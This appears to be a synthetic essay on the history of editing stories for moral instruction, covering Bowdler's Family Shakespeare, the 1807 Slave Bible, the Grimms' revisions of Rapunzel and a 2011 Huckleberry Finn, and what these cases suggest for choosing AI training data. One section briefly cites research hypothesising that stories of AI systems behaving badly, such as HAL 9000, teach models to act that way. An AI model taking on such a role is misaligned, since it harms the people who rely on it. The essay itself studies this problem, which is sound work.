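# Editing stories for moral instruction: what it achieved, and what it suggests for AI training data

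## Why stories were edited for moral instruction, and how success can be judged

Editing stories for moral instruction means cutting, altering, retelling or annotating a story so that its readers learn the right lesson from it, or at least avoid a wrong one. The practice is more than two thousand years old. Plato wanted to edit Homer this way, Jesuit schoolmasters did it to Horace, and nineteenth-century English and American publishers sold edited versions of Shakespeare and the Bible. Companies now train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous collections of text that include stories. Researchers have begun to choose or write stories for this training in the hope that the models will behave better. They face the same problems as earlier editors. An altered story may stop making sense, and readers may notice the changes or fail to learn the lesson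 even if they don't notice.

### The kinds of editing

Expurgation is the removal of passages that somebody judges indecent, impious or harmful. It is also called bowdlerizing, after Bowdler, who left out of *The family Shakspeare* whatever "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". World Wide Words, a site on the history of English, traces the verb to 1836.

Adaptation is broader, because the editor remakes a work for a new audience by changing its wording, plot, length or form. Rosa Baughan, who prepared a Shakespeare for girls in the 1860s, cut *Hamlet* to fifteen pages, as Molly Yarn recounts in *The sanitized Shakespeare of Mary Lamb and Henrietta Bowdler*. In a retelling, the editor takes the plot of an older story and rewrites the whole text, as Charles and Mary Lamb did when they turned the plays into prose for children in *Tales from Shakespear* (1807). In patching, the editor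 alters selected parts and leaves the rest alone. Yarn gives an example from Queen's College, London, in the 1890s, where a professor stopped a class in the middle of *Macbeth* and had the students cross out one word, so that the sleepwalking Lady Macbeth cried "Out thou spot."

An exemplar is a person or character whom a teacher holds up as a model of conduct. Homer's Odysseus, who resolves to keep his temper while other men insult him in his own house, was an exemplar of self-control for ancient teachers.

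These terms overlap. Every retelling is an adaptation, and an expurgator who swaps a coarse word for a polite one is also patching. In practice, the terms differ in how much of the old text survives, which matters because the surviving part may not agree with the new part. An editing trace is anything in a text that shows somebody altered it, such as a gap, a contradiction or a change of style. Lady Macbeth's "thou" is one for anyone who knows the original line.

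### Who edited, and what they wanted

Parents were often the first editors. Sarah Trimmer's *Sacred History* (1782) began as a manuscript introducing her own twelve children to the more innocent parts of the Bible, and she enlarged its scope when she saw that adults would buy it too. Schools edited on a larger scale. The Jesuit curriculum allowed Horace in the humanities class only with the obscenity removed. Churches edited for their own members. Wellesley's *'Too Much Succulence'* describes a Shakespeare folio from the English College in Valladolid that William Sankey, a seventeenth-century Jesuit, heavily redacted. Publishers edited wherever there was a market, and states wherever a ruler took an interest in the stage. Fathers and brothers had once controlled what a girl could read of Shakespeare, but Yarn notes that as cheap editions spread over the nineteenth century, teachers and school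 boards came to share that control.

All these editors wanted to keep out harmful material, teach a lesson, or both. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes both. The founders of the ideal city will censor storytellers and reject most of the tales then in circulation. They will drop Hesiod's account of how Cronos attacked his father Uranus and later suffered at the hands of his own son, even if it is true, because a young man who punished his father without limit could claim to be following the greatest of the gods. Socrates also wants stories to teach a lesson. Nurses and mothers should tell the approved stories, elders should teach that no citizen ever quarrelled with another, and the city should compel its poets to tell similar stories.

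Plato bases the case on the claims that children cannot tell allegory from literal statement and that opinions taken in so young are "indelible and unalterable". He offers no evidence for either claim, and the speakers in the dialogue agree on both without any.

Victorian expurgators relied on a similar premise, though they cared mostly about keeping harm out. Hunter (1969), reviewing *Dr. Bowdler's Legacy*, quotes the book's author as saying that many of them believed delicacy is "like virginity, something that you can only lose once". If that were so, cutting would be a sensible precaution, because readers could always go back to a good passage they had missed but could never recover from a bad one they had read. It would also be moderate compared with what the American poet Sidney Lanier wanted, since Hunter quotes him as wishing to wipe the eighteenth-century novel from the face of the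 earth. The people needing protection, according to Time's *Books*, were the young and the lower classes, and almost every expurgator described the work as a duty towards them.

Plutarch (1927 translation) was an early dissenter. In *Quomodo adolescens poetas audire debeat*, an essay on how the young should listen to poetry, he thought it neither possible nor profitable to keep an older boy away from the poets. He would cut poetry's excesses, but he put most of his effort into training the reader's judgement. If he was right, the editors should have focused on teaching readers to judge stories rather than on changing the stories.

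### Censorship and voluntary expurgation

*Dr. Bowdler's Legacy*, the book Hunter was reviewing, is a history of expurgated books in England and America by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth. Perrin distinguished expurgation from censorship, arguing that governments usually impose censorship, whereas bowdlerism is "a voluntary act" (the phrase appears in Whiki's *Perrin 1969*, a scholar's online reading notes on the book). Sir Henry Herbert, Master of the Revels to Charles II, imposed censorship when he ordered the managers of the two licensed playhouses to send him every old play they meant to stage, "that they may be reformed of prophanes and ribaldry". Noah Webster, the American dictionary-maker, acted voluntarily when he published a Bible in 1833 that kept every incident but changed the words.

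A voluntary edition has to find buyers, and the unedited work usually stays on sale beside it, so readers can compare the two. The Lambs counted on the original being available. In their preface, they imagine a brother who has the complete Shakespeare picking out passages fit to read to his sister.

But the act is voluntary only for the editor and the buyer, not for the child, and when a school board picks the edition for a whole district, it differs little from state control. Later scholars used the word "censorship" more broadly. According to a Getty essay, histories of censorship used to chronicle official legal suppression, until the influence of the philosopher Michel Foucault led scholars to look for power in private hands as well. Perrin's narrower usage is still more useful for judging editions, because it separates texts that people wanted from texts that authority forced on them.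 A company that selects the training text for its own language model is acting voluntarily, and the model is in the child's position.

### Four tests of success

An edited story can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to judge four things separately. *Reach* is whether the edition got to its intended readers. *Sense* is whether the story still held together. *Notice* is whether readers were unaware of the editing or, if they knew about it, didn't mind. *Conduct* is whether anyone's beliefs or behaviour changed as the editor hoped.

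Records of how widely these books circulated are fairly good because printers and publishers kept counts. In 1828 William Alexander, a Quaker with his own printing business, planned a Bible that would physically separate the passages for reading aloud from those for private study, but only six of its twenty parts came out. The Family Shakespeare had run to 15,250 sets by its final order in 1900. These figures don't show whether children read the copies their families owned.

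Sense is even easier to check, because anyone can compare the edited text with the original. Time's reviewer retells the case of an editor who objected to the oath in Matthew Prior's line "You've thrust your finger God knows where!" and replaced "God" with dashes. This left the indecency in place and drew attention to it.

The evidence on whether readers noticed the editing is patchy, and it probably overstates how often they did. It consists largely of reviews, letters and memoirs, mostly by adults who already knew the originals, and readers who noticed nothing had nothing to write down. Yarn quotes a reviewer who objected that the Lambs, by telling girls there were parts of Shakespeare they should not read yet, had supplied "a stimulus to juvenile curiosity". She also describes how the men in Emily Dickinson's Shakespeare club offered to mark the questionable passages in everyone's copy,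 and the women refused because they did not want those passages emphasised. Some editors did not try to hide their work. The eighteenth-century edition known as Bell's Shakespeare printed the indecent lines in italics, as a signal to skip them. Its readers knew what the editor thought of those lines and could still be content with the edition.

Hardly anyone measured readers' conduct after they read edited stories until the twentieth century, and the earlier evidence that survives is mostly editors' hopes and critics' opinions. Even a conscientious Victorian would have struggled to find out whether the editing worked. The families who bought purified books were presumably the ones already watching their children closely, so good behaviour in those children would show little about the books. A fair test would compare the later conduct of two similar groups of readers, one given the edited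 story and the other the original. Without such a test, a large print run is evidence only of what parents wanted for their children.

The case against the expurgators has the same gap. According to Time, the implicit point of Perrin's book is that tampering with texts is a loser's game. His very funny examples show that edited books often read badly, but neither mockery nor sales figures are evidence of whether those books formed readers' character.

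### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. At the start of training, its predictions are useless. Developers run real text through the model, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. They repeat this on a vast scale.

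Pretraining is the first and longest stage of this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, who published the training data along with the finished models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, including a large number of academic papers.

Predicting how a story continues requires some grasp of its characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda knows and what David wants. The paper therefore compares a pretrained model to an author and calls the characters it can simulate personas. These personas come from everything in the training text, including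 real people, characters in novels and robots in films.

Pretraining differs from a child's reading of a storybook because it rewards accurate prediction of the villain as much as of the hero. A model that reads *Macbeth* gets better at continuing the speech of murderers, and it learns that murder is wrong only to the extent that the surrounding text makes that judgment predictable.

Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Developers typically continue next-token prediction on more specialised material, such as code, mathematics, and instructions with answers, while keeping some general text in the mixture. This stage uses much less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, followed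 by another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, to extend its handling of long documents.

Post-training then uses conversations between a user and an assistant to shape how the model behaves as an assistant. Olmo 3's developers trained the model to imitate sample assistant answers, then to favour the better answer in pairs of better and worse ones. Finally, they had it produce its own answers and reinforced the ones that scored well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total for post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining text. Nearly all the text such a model is trained on, stories included, therefore comes before post-training.

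### Why developers care which stories a model reads

If Marks and colleagues are right, post-training selects and refines one of the characters a model learned in pretraining, so the quality of those characters matters. Some fictional AIs are poor role models. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, names HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and recommends that developers put more positive "AI role models" into the training data. Plato raised the same concern about the story of Cronos, which he thought set a bad example for young listeners.

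Two research groups have stated this worry as a hypothesis. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) suggests that when a model meets a situation its safety training did not cover, it falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI, and that it probably learned those expectations from science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) considers all discussion of AI, both factual and fictional. If most of it describes AI systems behaving badly, models may learn that this is how an AI normally behaves, which would make the descriptions self-fulfilling.

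How much weight this deserves depends partly on how far the persona theory is right. Marks and colleagues, who support the theory, are unsure how complete an account it gives. Anthropic, which also supports it, adds that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and may keep growing, in which case the characters in pretraining text could have less influence on later models.

Developers who take the hypothesis seriously can remove bad stories, alter them, or add good ones. Alignment data is text that developers choose or write to make a model behave as they intend. A synthetic document is text of this kind that a language model writes, often as an ordinary article or story.

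The four tests also apply to models, but they differ in which are easy and which are hard. Reach is hardly in doubt, because the developer decides what goes into the training text and how many times it appears. Conduct, which the Victorians could not measure, becomes the easiest to test, because a developer can train two copies of a model, one with the edited stories and one without, and put both through the same situations as often as necessary. Sense and notice are harder to judge, because a child given a purified *Macbeth* has usually not read the original, while a language model may well have been trained on the original and a great deal of commentary long before it reaches the edited version.

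## Cutting passages: the Family Shakespeare and the Bible for enslaved readers

Cutting looks like the safest way to edit a story, since every remaining word is the author's own. In 1807, English editors used it to produce an edition of Shakespeare for family reading and a selection from the Bible for enslaved people in the West Indies. The Shakespeare editors cut roughly a tenth of the text, while the Bible editors cut most of theirs.

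### The Bowdlers' method

Henrietta Bowdler anonymously published the first *Family Shakespeare*, which contained twenty plays in four volumes. She wanted to do in print what her father had done aloud. Her model, as Yarn describes it, was a father of good taste who reads Shakespeare to his family and skips anything that might make them blush. Golda Meir Library's *The Family Shakespeare* quotes her promise to offer the plays' beauties "unmixed with any thing that can raise a blush on the cheek of modesty", and her boast that she had not added a single line, but credits both to her brother Thomas. That mistake dates from 1809 and remained in the British Museum's records until about 1910.

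Her cutting was uneven. In the doctoral thesis *A Critical and Historical Analysis of Charles and Mary Lamb's Tales*, Skinner (2011) found that she kept a Falstaff who unbuttons his trousers after dinner, yet cut harmless passages because they bored her. Thomas took over the project and in 1818 published 36 plays in ten volumes, restoring what she had cut only because it was dull. On the title page, which *The Bowdler Shakespeare* reproduces from an 1853 printing, he assured buyers that "nothing is added to the original text". According to EBSCO, he removed more than 10 percent of Shakespeare's text and made more than a hundred alterations to each of *Hamlet* and *Romeo and Juliet*.

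Bowdler sometimes broke his own rule by replacing words. "Damned Glendower" became "vile Glendower", Falstaff's "belly" became his "body", and Viola in *Twelfth Night* disguised herself as a page instead of a eunuch. But most of his changes were omissions, many of them tiny. He cut the mild oath "Faith" from Sir Andrew's line "Faith, I'll home to-morrow", though he left the same oath in *Macbeth*.

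The porter's speech in *Macbeth* is an example of a larger cut. Just after the king's murder, a hungover porter hears knocking and imagines that he keeps the gate of hell. He pretends to admit a farmer who hanged himself, a liar who committed treason "for God's sake", and a thieving tailor. Then he jokes about what drink does to lust. Bowdler removed hell, the sinners and the joke, which left a man grumbling about the noise. The plot needs only somebody to open the door, and Skinner concludes that the cut did not harm the story's coherence.

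The speech itself suffered more from the cuts. Shakespeare's porter tells the farmer, "Come in time; have napkins enough about you; here you'll sweat for't". The napkins are handkerchiefs for wiping away sweat in hell. Bowdler cut the farmer and the sweating but kept the napkins, so his porter tells an unknown caller to bring handkerchiefs for no apparent reason. This is an editing trace, though a family listening to the play probably took it for one more odd phrase in an old text.

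Bowdler mainly removed coarse language, so his edits were modest as moral instruction. He cut Sir Toby's and Sir Andrew's sexual banter in *Twelfth Night*, but the two knights still get drunk every night. They and their friends still trick the steward Malvolio with a forged love letter and lock him in a dark room, and nobody punishes them. Bowdler added no comment condemning the prank. A child who heard his version would pick up fewer coarse expressions than from the original, but would meet much the same examples of conduct.

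Even so, some cuts changed how a character's behaviour looked. Skinner reports that Bowdler removed Caliban's wish to rape Miranda from *The Tempest*. In Shakespeare's text, Prospero says he confined Caliban because Caliban tried to rape her. Without that reason, the main thing against Caliban is that he is a monster, and Prospero seems a harsher master. Yet Bowdler kept a later scene in which Caliban promises Miranda to a drunken butler and says she will bear the man a "brave brood".

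Skinner also faults Bowdler's treatment of *King Lear*. When Lear asks who can tell him who he is, Bowdler's text gives the Fool's answer, "Lear's shadow", to Lear himself, so he seems to understand his fall before he goes mad. But Skinner takes the original wording from a modern edition rather than Isaac Reed's 1813 edition, which Bowdler worked from, so the change may not have been Bowdler's.

### Three plays that Bowdler could not simply cut

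An editor can cut a passage with little harm to the story when nothing later depends on it. The porter's jokes have no consequences, so cutting them loses only some humor. If an offensive passage causes later events, the editor has to keep it or leave those events unexplained. Bowdler met this difficulty in *Henry IV*, *Othello* and *Measure for Measure*, and gave each a special preface.

*Henry IV* was the easiest of these plays to edit. The young Prince Hal drinks with the fat knight Falstaff and his disreputable friends, then gives them up when he becomes king. Bowdler saw that Hal's reform depends on his having kept bad company, so he left Falstaff in. He cut the coarser talk, including Hal's joke that in a civil war he and his friends will buy maidenheads "as they buy hob-nails, by the hundreds". Skinner points out that Bowdler's Hal is less of a rake, so his reform is less impressive.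 This worked against Bowdler's moral purpose, because the reform is the most morally instructive part of the play.

Bowdler treated the prostitute Doll Tearsheet differently. He thought her indefensible and removed her altogether, along with a whole tavern scene and every later mention of her. He kept Mistress Quickly, the hostess, because he thought she "completes" Falstaff's character. Skinner finds the distinction subjective, since both women join in the same revels. It was at least practical, because later scenes depend little on Doll and Bowdler could cut her without disrupting them.

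Bowdler could not use this solution in *Othello*. Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has slept with Cassio, and Othello kills her. Bowdler ranked adultery next to murder among crimes, but he recognised that without the accusation there was no tragedy, so he kept the plot and softened the words. Shakespeare's Iago wakes Desdemona's father by shouting that "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs". In Bowdler's version they "are now together". This gives the father less reason to be frantic, though he would probably still understand that Iago meant sex.

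A cut in the fourth act did more damage. Othello asks what Cassio has said about Desdemona. Iago answers "Lie", Othello asks "With her?", and Iago replies "With her, on her; what you will". Othello then begins to rave. Bowdler removed every line that contains the word "lie". His Iago says only "I know not what he did", and Othello immediately starts talking incoherently about confessions and a handkerchief. An adult can fill the gap from earlier scenes, but a child might well wonder what had upset him. Skinner concedes that the cut weakens Iago's villainy. This matters because Bowdler justified including the play as a warning against jealousy, and making Iago's lies less persuasive teaches the reader less about how a decent man comes to believe them.

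Bowdler was not satisfied with the result. He told readers who still found *Othello* unsuitable to transfer it "from the parlour to the cabinet", that is, to read it in private. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the scholar Adam Kitzes called this advice ironic, since the edition was meant to let families read the plays aloud.

In *Measure for Measure* Angelo, who governs Vienna in the Duke's absence, condemns a young man named Claudio to death for getting his fiancée pregnant. He then offers to spare him if Claudio's sister Isabella will sleep with him. Bowdler admired Isabella, who refuses, and wanted the play in his collection for her sake. But he found the indecent expressions "so interwoven with the story" that he could hardly separate them. In 1818 he gave up and printed an acting version by John Philip Kemble. He tried again for the edition of 1820, and said he trusted that he had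 succeeded. He changed "He hath got his friend with child" to "His friend's with child by him", which is more polite but keeps the pregnancy, because the plot depends on it.

Bowdler also objected to the ending. Angelo had abandoned his fiancée, Mariana, when she lost her fortune, and slandered her to excuse himself. Later, believing that Isabella has kept her side of the bargain, he orders Claudio's execution anyway. The Duke pardons him, and Mariana hopes he will be a better husband for having been "a little bad". Bowdler thought the Duke should at least have banished Angelo, but he could not make that change by cutting. He would have had to write a new ending, as Nahum Tate did in 1681 when he let Cordelia survive *King Lear* and marry Edgar, and Bowdler had promised on his title page to add nothing.

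Kitzes (2013), in *The Hazards of Expurgation*, argues that in editing this play, Bowdler was trying to reconcile a longing for the sociable, spoken literary culture he associated with Samuel Johnson and an acceptance of the plays as carefully edited printed texts. This helps explain why the problem was so hard. A father reading aloud can watch his children's faces and skip a speech or choose another play, while an editor has to settle every line in advance for families he doesn't know.

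### What reviewers and buyers made of it

Reviewers disagreed from the start about whether the Bowdlers had cut too much or too little. In 1807 the *British Critic* called Henrietta's edition a mutilation, while the *Christian Observer* complained that she had left in too much harmful matter. The *Monthly Review* welcomed it as the kind of "castrated version" that had "long been desirable". Skinner takes "castrated version" for an insult, but the longer quotation in Whiki shows that the reviewer approved.

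Thomas's edition split opinion in the same way. In 1820 the *Monthly Review* wrote that "the nicest person has the nastiest ideas" and accused him of cutting so much that the plays no longer held together. Two years later John Rogers Pittman, a clergyman, complained that Bowdler had altered the plays with poor judgment and had not purified them enough. Pittman was not neutral, because he made the complaint at the front of his own rival edition, the *School-Shakespeare*.

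An editor attacked from both sides may still have got the balance wrong, because both complaints could be true of the same book. Bowdler damaged the sense of *Othello*, and by his own account he also left in things unfit for family reading.

The most influential praise came from Francis Jeffrey in the *Edinburgh Review*. *Bowdlerized Shakespeare*, in First Things, quotes him as finding it undeniable that Shakespeare contained passages a father could not read aloud to his children. He wrote that almost everyone must have felt the "extreme awkwardness, and even distress" of coming upon one too late to avoid it. His argument concerns the comfort of the person reading aloud, which the edition could provide whether or not it improved the children.

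Buyers agreed with Jeffrey, and new editions appeared every few years into the 1880s. The number of competing expurgated Shakespeares rose from seven in 1850 to nearly fifty by 1900. In 1894 the poet Swinburne, who was no prude, wrote that "no man ever did better service to Shakespeare" than Bowdler, because he had made it possible to give the plays to intelligent children. Bowdler's name became an object of mockery mostly in the twentieth century.

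Skinner's thesis is largely a defence against that mockery. He argues that Bowdler cut with care, preferred omission to rewriting, made exceptions when a play required them, and admitted in print where he had failed. Skinner contrasts him with adapters such as Tate, and with American school publishers of the 1980s who sold a trimmed *Romeo and Juliet* without telling anyone. The defence is convincing on Bowdler's methods and candour. Skinner goes too far when he says Bowdler would not damage a story's integrity for moral purity, because Skinner's own examples include a weakened Iago, a prince with less to repent of, and a missing character.

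Neither side produced evidence that the edition affected children's morals. John Bowdler the younger, a nephew of Thomas and Henrietta, also wanted to keep the young from corruption, but he thought, also without offering evidence, that leaving offensive passages out of their lessons would not do it, because "prohibition always provokes desire".

### The Bible for enslaved readers

*Select Parts of the Holy Bible*, now usually called the Slave Bible, came out in London in 1807, the year Parliament abolished the slave trade. According to its full title, it was for the use of slaves in the British West Indies. A missionary society produced it under Beilby Porteus, the Bishop of London, who had founded the society in 1794 and campaigned against the trade.

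*Select parts of the Holy Bible* (Whyte, 2020), a description of the University of Glasgow's copy, reports that the editors left out 90 percent of the Old Testament and half of the New, including all the Psalms and the Book of Revelation. They added nothing to the King James text. The Two Cities' *The Slave Bible*, an analysis by the biblical scholar Brandon Hurlbert, found no sign that they had removed individual words or sentences, as the Bowdlers did. They kept or dropped whole chapters, except for a passage of Isaiah that Christians read as a prophecy of Jesus.

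Cutting whole chapters avoids oddities like the porter's napkins, because each surviving chapter is unchanged. But it leaves gaps between chapters, one of them very large. At the end of Genesis 45, Jacob learns that his son Joseph is alive in Egypt and decides to go to him. The next chapter in the selection is Exodus 19, in which Jacob's descendants are camped in the desert at Mount Sinai. Everything between is missing, including their enslavement by the Egyptians, the plagues, and their escape under Moses.

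The obvious explanation is that the editors did not want enslaved people to read about a successful escape from slavery. The Museum of the Bible in Washington took this view when it exhibited a copy in 2018. McKillop-Mash takes the same view in *The ‘Slave Bible’ of 1807*, an article for Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, writing that the editors worked carefully "to remove any mention of people freeing themselves from bondage".

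Hurlbert (2023), in *The Slave Bible*, shows that if this was the editors' aim, they carried it out badly. At the start of the Ten Commandments, God still tells the Israelites that he brought them "out of the house of bondage", and more than a dozen other references to the escape from Egypt survive. The editors kept Isaiah's call to "let the oppressed go free" and the passage in Luke where Jesus preaches "deliverance to the captives", both of which abolitionists used in sermons. They also dropped texts that slaveholders liked to quote, including the law in Leviticus that let Israelites own foreigners as slaves. Hurlbert thinks the main purpose was to convert people, and he points to a missionary tract of the period that summarised Genesis and Exodus in nearly the same way.

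The editors discarded nine tenths of the Old Testament, so the absence of any particular passage is weaker evidence of their motives than either side supposes. This applies to both the law in Leviticus and the prophets' attacks on unpaid labour. The references they kept to the escape from Egypt are better evidence, and suggest that they did not purge the text line by line. But they left out the escape itself, which is a major story, and anyone selecting chapters simply to teach the Bible's story had good reason to include it.

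Porteus's own words also suggest that the purpose was not purely religious. Akomiah-Conteh quotes him asking for scripture on "the duties of slaves towards their masters". In an open letter of 1808 he assured planters that Christianity taught "humility, content, patience, subordination". Hurlbert allows that this may have been salesmanship, because missionaries could not work on a plantation without its owner's permission. Even so, a book meant to win that permission had to be tolerable to owners. Most likely, the editors wanted converts and chose chapters that would not alarm slaveholders, without checking every verse.

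The result was awkward to read, whatever the editors intended. Someone who knew only this book would read repeatedly that God had freed a people from bondage, but never learn how. Filtering a language model's training text has the same problem, because removing a story does not remove other writers' references to it.

No one knows how many people read the selection. McKillop-Mash repeats a report that only three copies were known to survive. Whyte mentions a second, different edition, which might indicate some demand, but no print run or reader's account has turned up. According to Liberty Fund, it is unclear whether the society meant the book for enslaved readers or for the missionaries who taught them. In *England's Book of Shame*, Kocheri (2024) complained that nobody had yet done credible research on the motives behind the selection, its manufacture or its contents. Reaching enslaved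 readers would have been difficult in any case, because Sunday was the day they grew and sold their own food. Hurlbert notes that some had to choose between going to church and feeding themselves.

### Other routes to the missing stories

Even a widely distributed selection could not have kept the story of the escape from Egypt out of the West Indies. *Discourse and Counter-Discourses* (Burrell, 2025) describes how enslaved people encountered the Bible through chapels, through preachers who were or had been enslaved, and through complete Bibles that missionary societies handed out. Few could read, but those who could taught others. In 1832 a Baptist congregation at Falmouth, Jamaica, had 983 members and 2,500 enquirers, and about a hundred of the adults could read.

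The experience of John Smith, a missionary who arrived in Demerara in 1817, shows how hard it was to withhold a passage. That August he skipped part of Genesis 13 while reading to his congregation because it contained "a promise of deliverance", and he feared they would interpret it in a way he did not want. The editors of the 1807 selection had left out the same chapter. But Smith noticed that his listeners forgot some passages within five minutes and readily remembered others, especially those in which God defended the oppressed. Within a year he was choosing texts to suit their circumstances. In 1823, after some 12,000 people had joined a revolt with links to his chapel, he was put on trial, and witnesses testified that he had taught them about the escape from Egypt. The court sentenced him to death for complicity, and he died in prison.

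Eight years later Sam Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, led a much larger rising in Jamaica. Burrell lists four verses that scholars have associated with Sharpe's belief in freedom. Three of them, including "there is neither bond nor free", come from chapters that the 1807 editors omitted. The fourth, "No man can serve two masters", is in the Gospel of Matthew, which they printed in full. It is a warning against serving both God and money, and the editors presumably saw no danger in it. Sharpe's case suggests that a reader who cared enough about freedom could find support for it in a passage that nobody had thought to cut.

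These revolts don't show how the selection affected its readers, if it had any. Burrell does not discuss the book, and nothing connects the rebels with it. Burrell also doubts that scripture was the main cause of either revolt. In both colonies, the immediate trigger was a rumour that the king had already granted freedom and the planters were withholding it.

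## Replacing words and motives: Grimms' tales and modern reissues

Bowdler had promised to add nothing, so he was stuck whenever a later event depended on an offensive passage. An editor willing to replace the passage can write a new one that leads to the same event. But the new passage also has to fit the text the editor keeps, which the author wrote with the old one in mind.

Replacing words is harder when more of the story depends on them. An editor can change a schoolgirl's "tunic" to a "uniform" without changing anything else in the book, but changing why somebody acts, or how one character discovers another's secret, can affect the story right up to the last page.

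### Rapunzel in 1812 and 1857

Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm published the first volume of their German folk tales in 1812. *Die Metamorphosen der Grimmschen Märchen* counts seventeen editions up to 1858, seven of the full collection and ten of a shorter one. Wilhelm did most of the revising. The folklorist Maria Tatar traced the tales from manuscript through the successive editions. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Hard Facts of the Grimms' Fairy Tales*, Tatar argues that the brothers gave up their scholarly effort to salvage folk poetry, and that each edition moved further towards a "sanitized and stylized literary form".

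*Rapunzel* (Ashliman, 2000) sets the first (1812) and last (1857) versions of the Grimms' tale side by side in English. In both, a man steals rapunzel, a salad plant, from a neighbour's garden for his wife. The neighbour, a fairy in the first version and a sorceress in the last, catches him and demands the couple's child. She later shuts the girl in a tower with no door and climbs up by her hair, and a prince learns to do the same.

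| | 1812 | 1857 |
|---|---|---|
| The husband's excuse | His wife is pregnant, and refusing her would be dangerous | His wife will die if she can't eat the plant |
| The prince's visits | He comes every day and they live "in joy and pleasure" | He proposes, she accepts, and they plan her escape |
| How the secret comes out | Rapunzel asks why her clothes have grown too tight | Rapunzel asks why the old woman is harder to pull up than the prince |
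| The twins | Rapunzel gives birth after the fairy banishes her | They first appear when the prince finds her years later |
| The prince's eyes | He loses his sight in a fall from the tower | He falls into thorns, which poke out his eyes |

In the 1812 version, Rapunzel has been in the tower since she was twelve. She does not know that she is pregnant, so she does not realize what her question about her clothes reveals. Wilhelm wanted to hide the pregnancy but still needed the old woman to find out about the prince, so he had Rapunzel remark on the old woman's weight instead.

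The change turns Rapunzel from an innocent girl into a careless one, though nothing else in the tale suggests carelessness. In the 1857 version, she has agreed to marry the prince and arranged for him to come in the evenings, because the old woman comes by day. She has also asked him to bring silk so that she can weave a ladder and leave. She has every reason to keep quiet, yet she mentions him to the old woman.

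The old woman replies "You godless child" in both versions. In 1812 she has just learned that Rapunzel is pregnant. In 1857 she has learned only that a man visits, and Wilhelm added a line in which she complains that Rapunzel has deceived her, evidently because he saw that her anger needed a new reason.

Wilhelm was less careful with the twins. He took their birth out of the sentence about Rapunzel's exile but left the children in the reunion scene. The story is still consistent, and an adult can work it out, because the couple have promised to marry and the later text calls Rapunzel the prince's "beloved wife". But a child might well ask where the twins came from, and Wilhelm was presumably trying to avoid that question.

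A smaller trace of the earlier text remains near the beginning. In the 1857 version, the husband doesn't mention a pregnancy, but the sorceress still demands the child his wife will bear. Readers can attribute this to magic.

Wilhelm revised the collection several times and left the twins as they were. Ashliman places the most significant revisions in the second edition of 1819, while Carleton College's *Rapunzel* dates the major edits of this tale to 1837 and 1850.

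The moral improvement is also doubtful. The couple behave more respectably in the later version, but they also suffer more. Wilhelm seems to have thought sex unsuitable for children but cruelty acceptable. He added the thorns, and he had the sorceress tell the prince that the cat has got Rapunzel and will scratch his eyes out as well.

### From mothers to stepmothers

In the 1812 version of "Hansel and Gretel", the children's own mother persuades her husband to abandon them in the woods. Snow White's persecutor is also her mother. *The Dark Side of the Grimm Fairy Tales* reports that the Grimms turned both women into stepmothers in later editions.

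Changing the mother to a stepmother was easy in "Hansel and Gretel", because the plot doesn't depend on her being the children's birth mother. "Snow White" needed more work, because the mother in the 1812 version first wishes for a beautiful daughter and then hates her for her beauty. To make the persecutor a stepmother, an editor has to have the mother die after making the wish and then introduce a second wife.

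Both stories still make sense, but the motives are different. A mother who abandons her children because there isn't enough food is frightening, and her story suggests what hunger can do to a family. A stepmother gives readers an easier explanation, that the children were not hers. The change protects mothers' reputation by damaging stepmothers', but it doesn't improve that of Hansel and Gretel's father, who is still their own parent and still agrees to the plan.

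The Grimms made at least one such replacement before they printed anything. They heard versions of "The Girl Without Hands" in which the father was incestuous, but in every edition they gave his part to the devil, so comparing all seventeen editions would not reveal the change.

### One word in *Huckleberry Finn*

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1885), the son of a town drunkard tells how he travelled down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. The characters use a racial slur for Black people 218 times. In 2011 the Twain scholar Alan Gribben and a small Alabama press, NewSouth Books, published an edition that replaced each use with "slave". The edition also included *Tom Sawyer*, with "Injun Joe" changed to "Indian Joe".

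In *An excerpt from the editor's introduction*, Gribben (2011) says that for nearly forty years he replaced the racial slur with "slave" when reading aloud to classes and reading groups, and that he could see his listeners' relief. When he lectured around Alabama in 2009, teachers told him they felt they could no longer assign either book. He also cites the Black poet Langston Hughes, who wrote that African Americans disliked the slur in any book, however sympathetic. Gribben admits that the text loses some of its force, but he considers the loss small.

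He chose "slave" as the word "closest in meaning and implication", but it refers to a legal condition, while the slur refers to a race. Most of the Black characters in the novel are enslaved, so the substitute usually fits. It does not fit when Huck's father rages about a Black professor from Ohio, who dresses well, speaks several languages and can vote at home. The man's freedom infuriates him. *Life on the Mississippi (Improved)*, a Visual Thesaurus column by the lexicographer Orin Hargraves, quotes the NewSouth version of this speech, in which the professor is "a free slave there from Ohio".

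Hargraves calls this an oxymoron. He also finds it odd that a violent, drunken racist would avoid the more offensive word in the middle of a rant. A change meant to affect only vocabulary has altered a character and made his complaint nonsensical. A human editor reading line by line could have written "a free Black man" here, but a word-replacement rule applies the same swap everywhere. Anyone rewriting web text by rule to train a language model would run the same risk.

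The substitute works well elsewhere. Huck tells Aunt Sally that a steamboat explosion "killed a slave", and she answers that this was lucky, "because sometimes people do get hurt". Gribben uses the exchange to show that the racism Twain attacked is still visible in the edited text. He is right about this passage, because Aunt Sally's remark is just as heartless with the new word.

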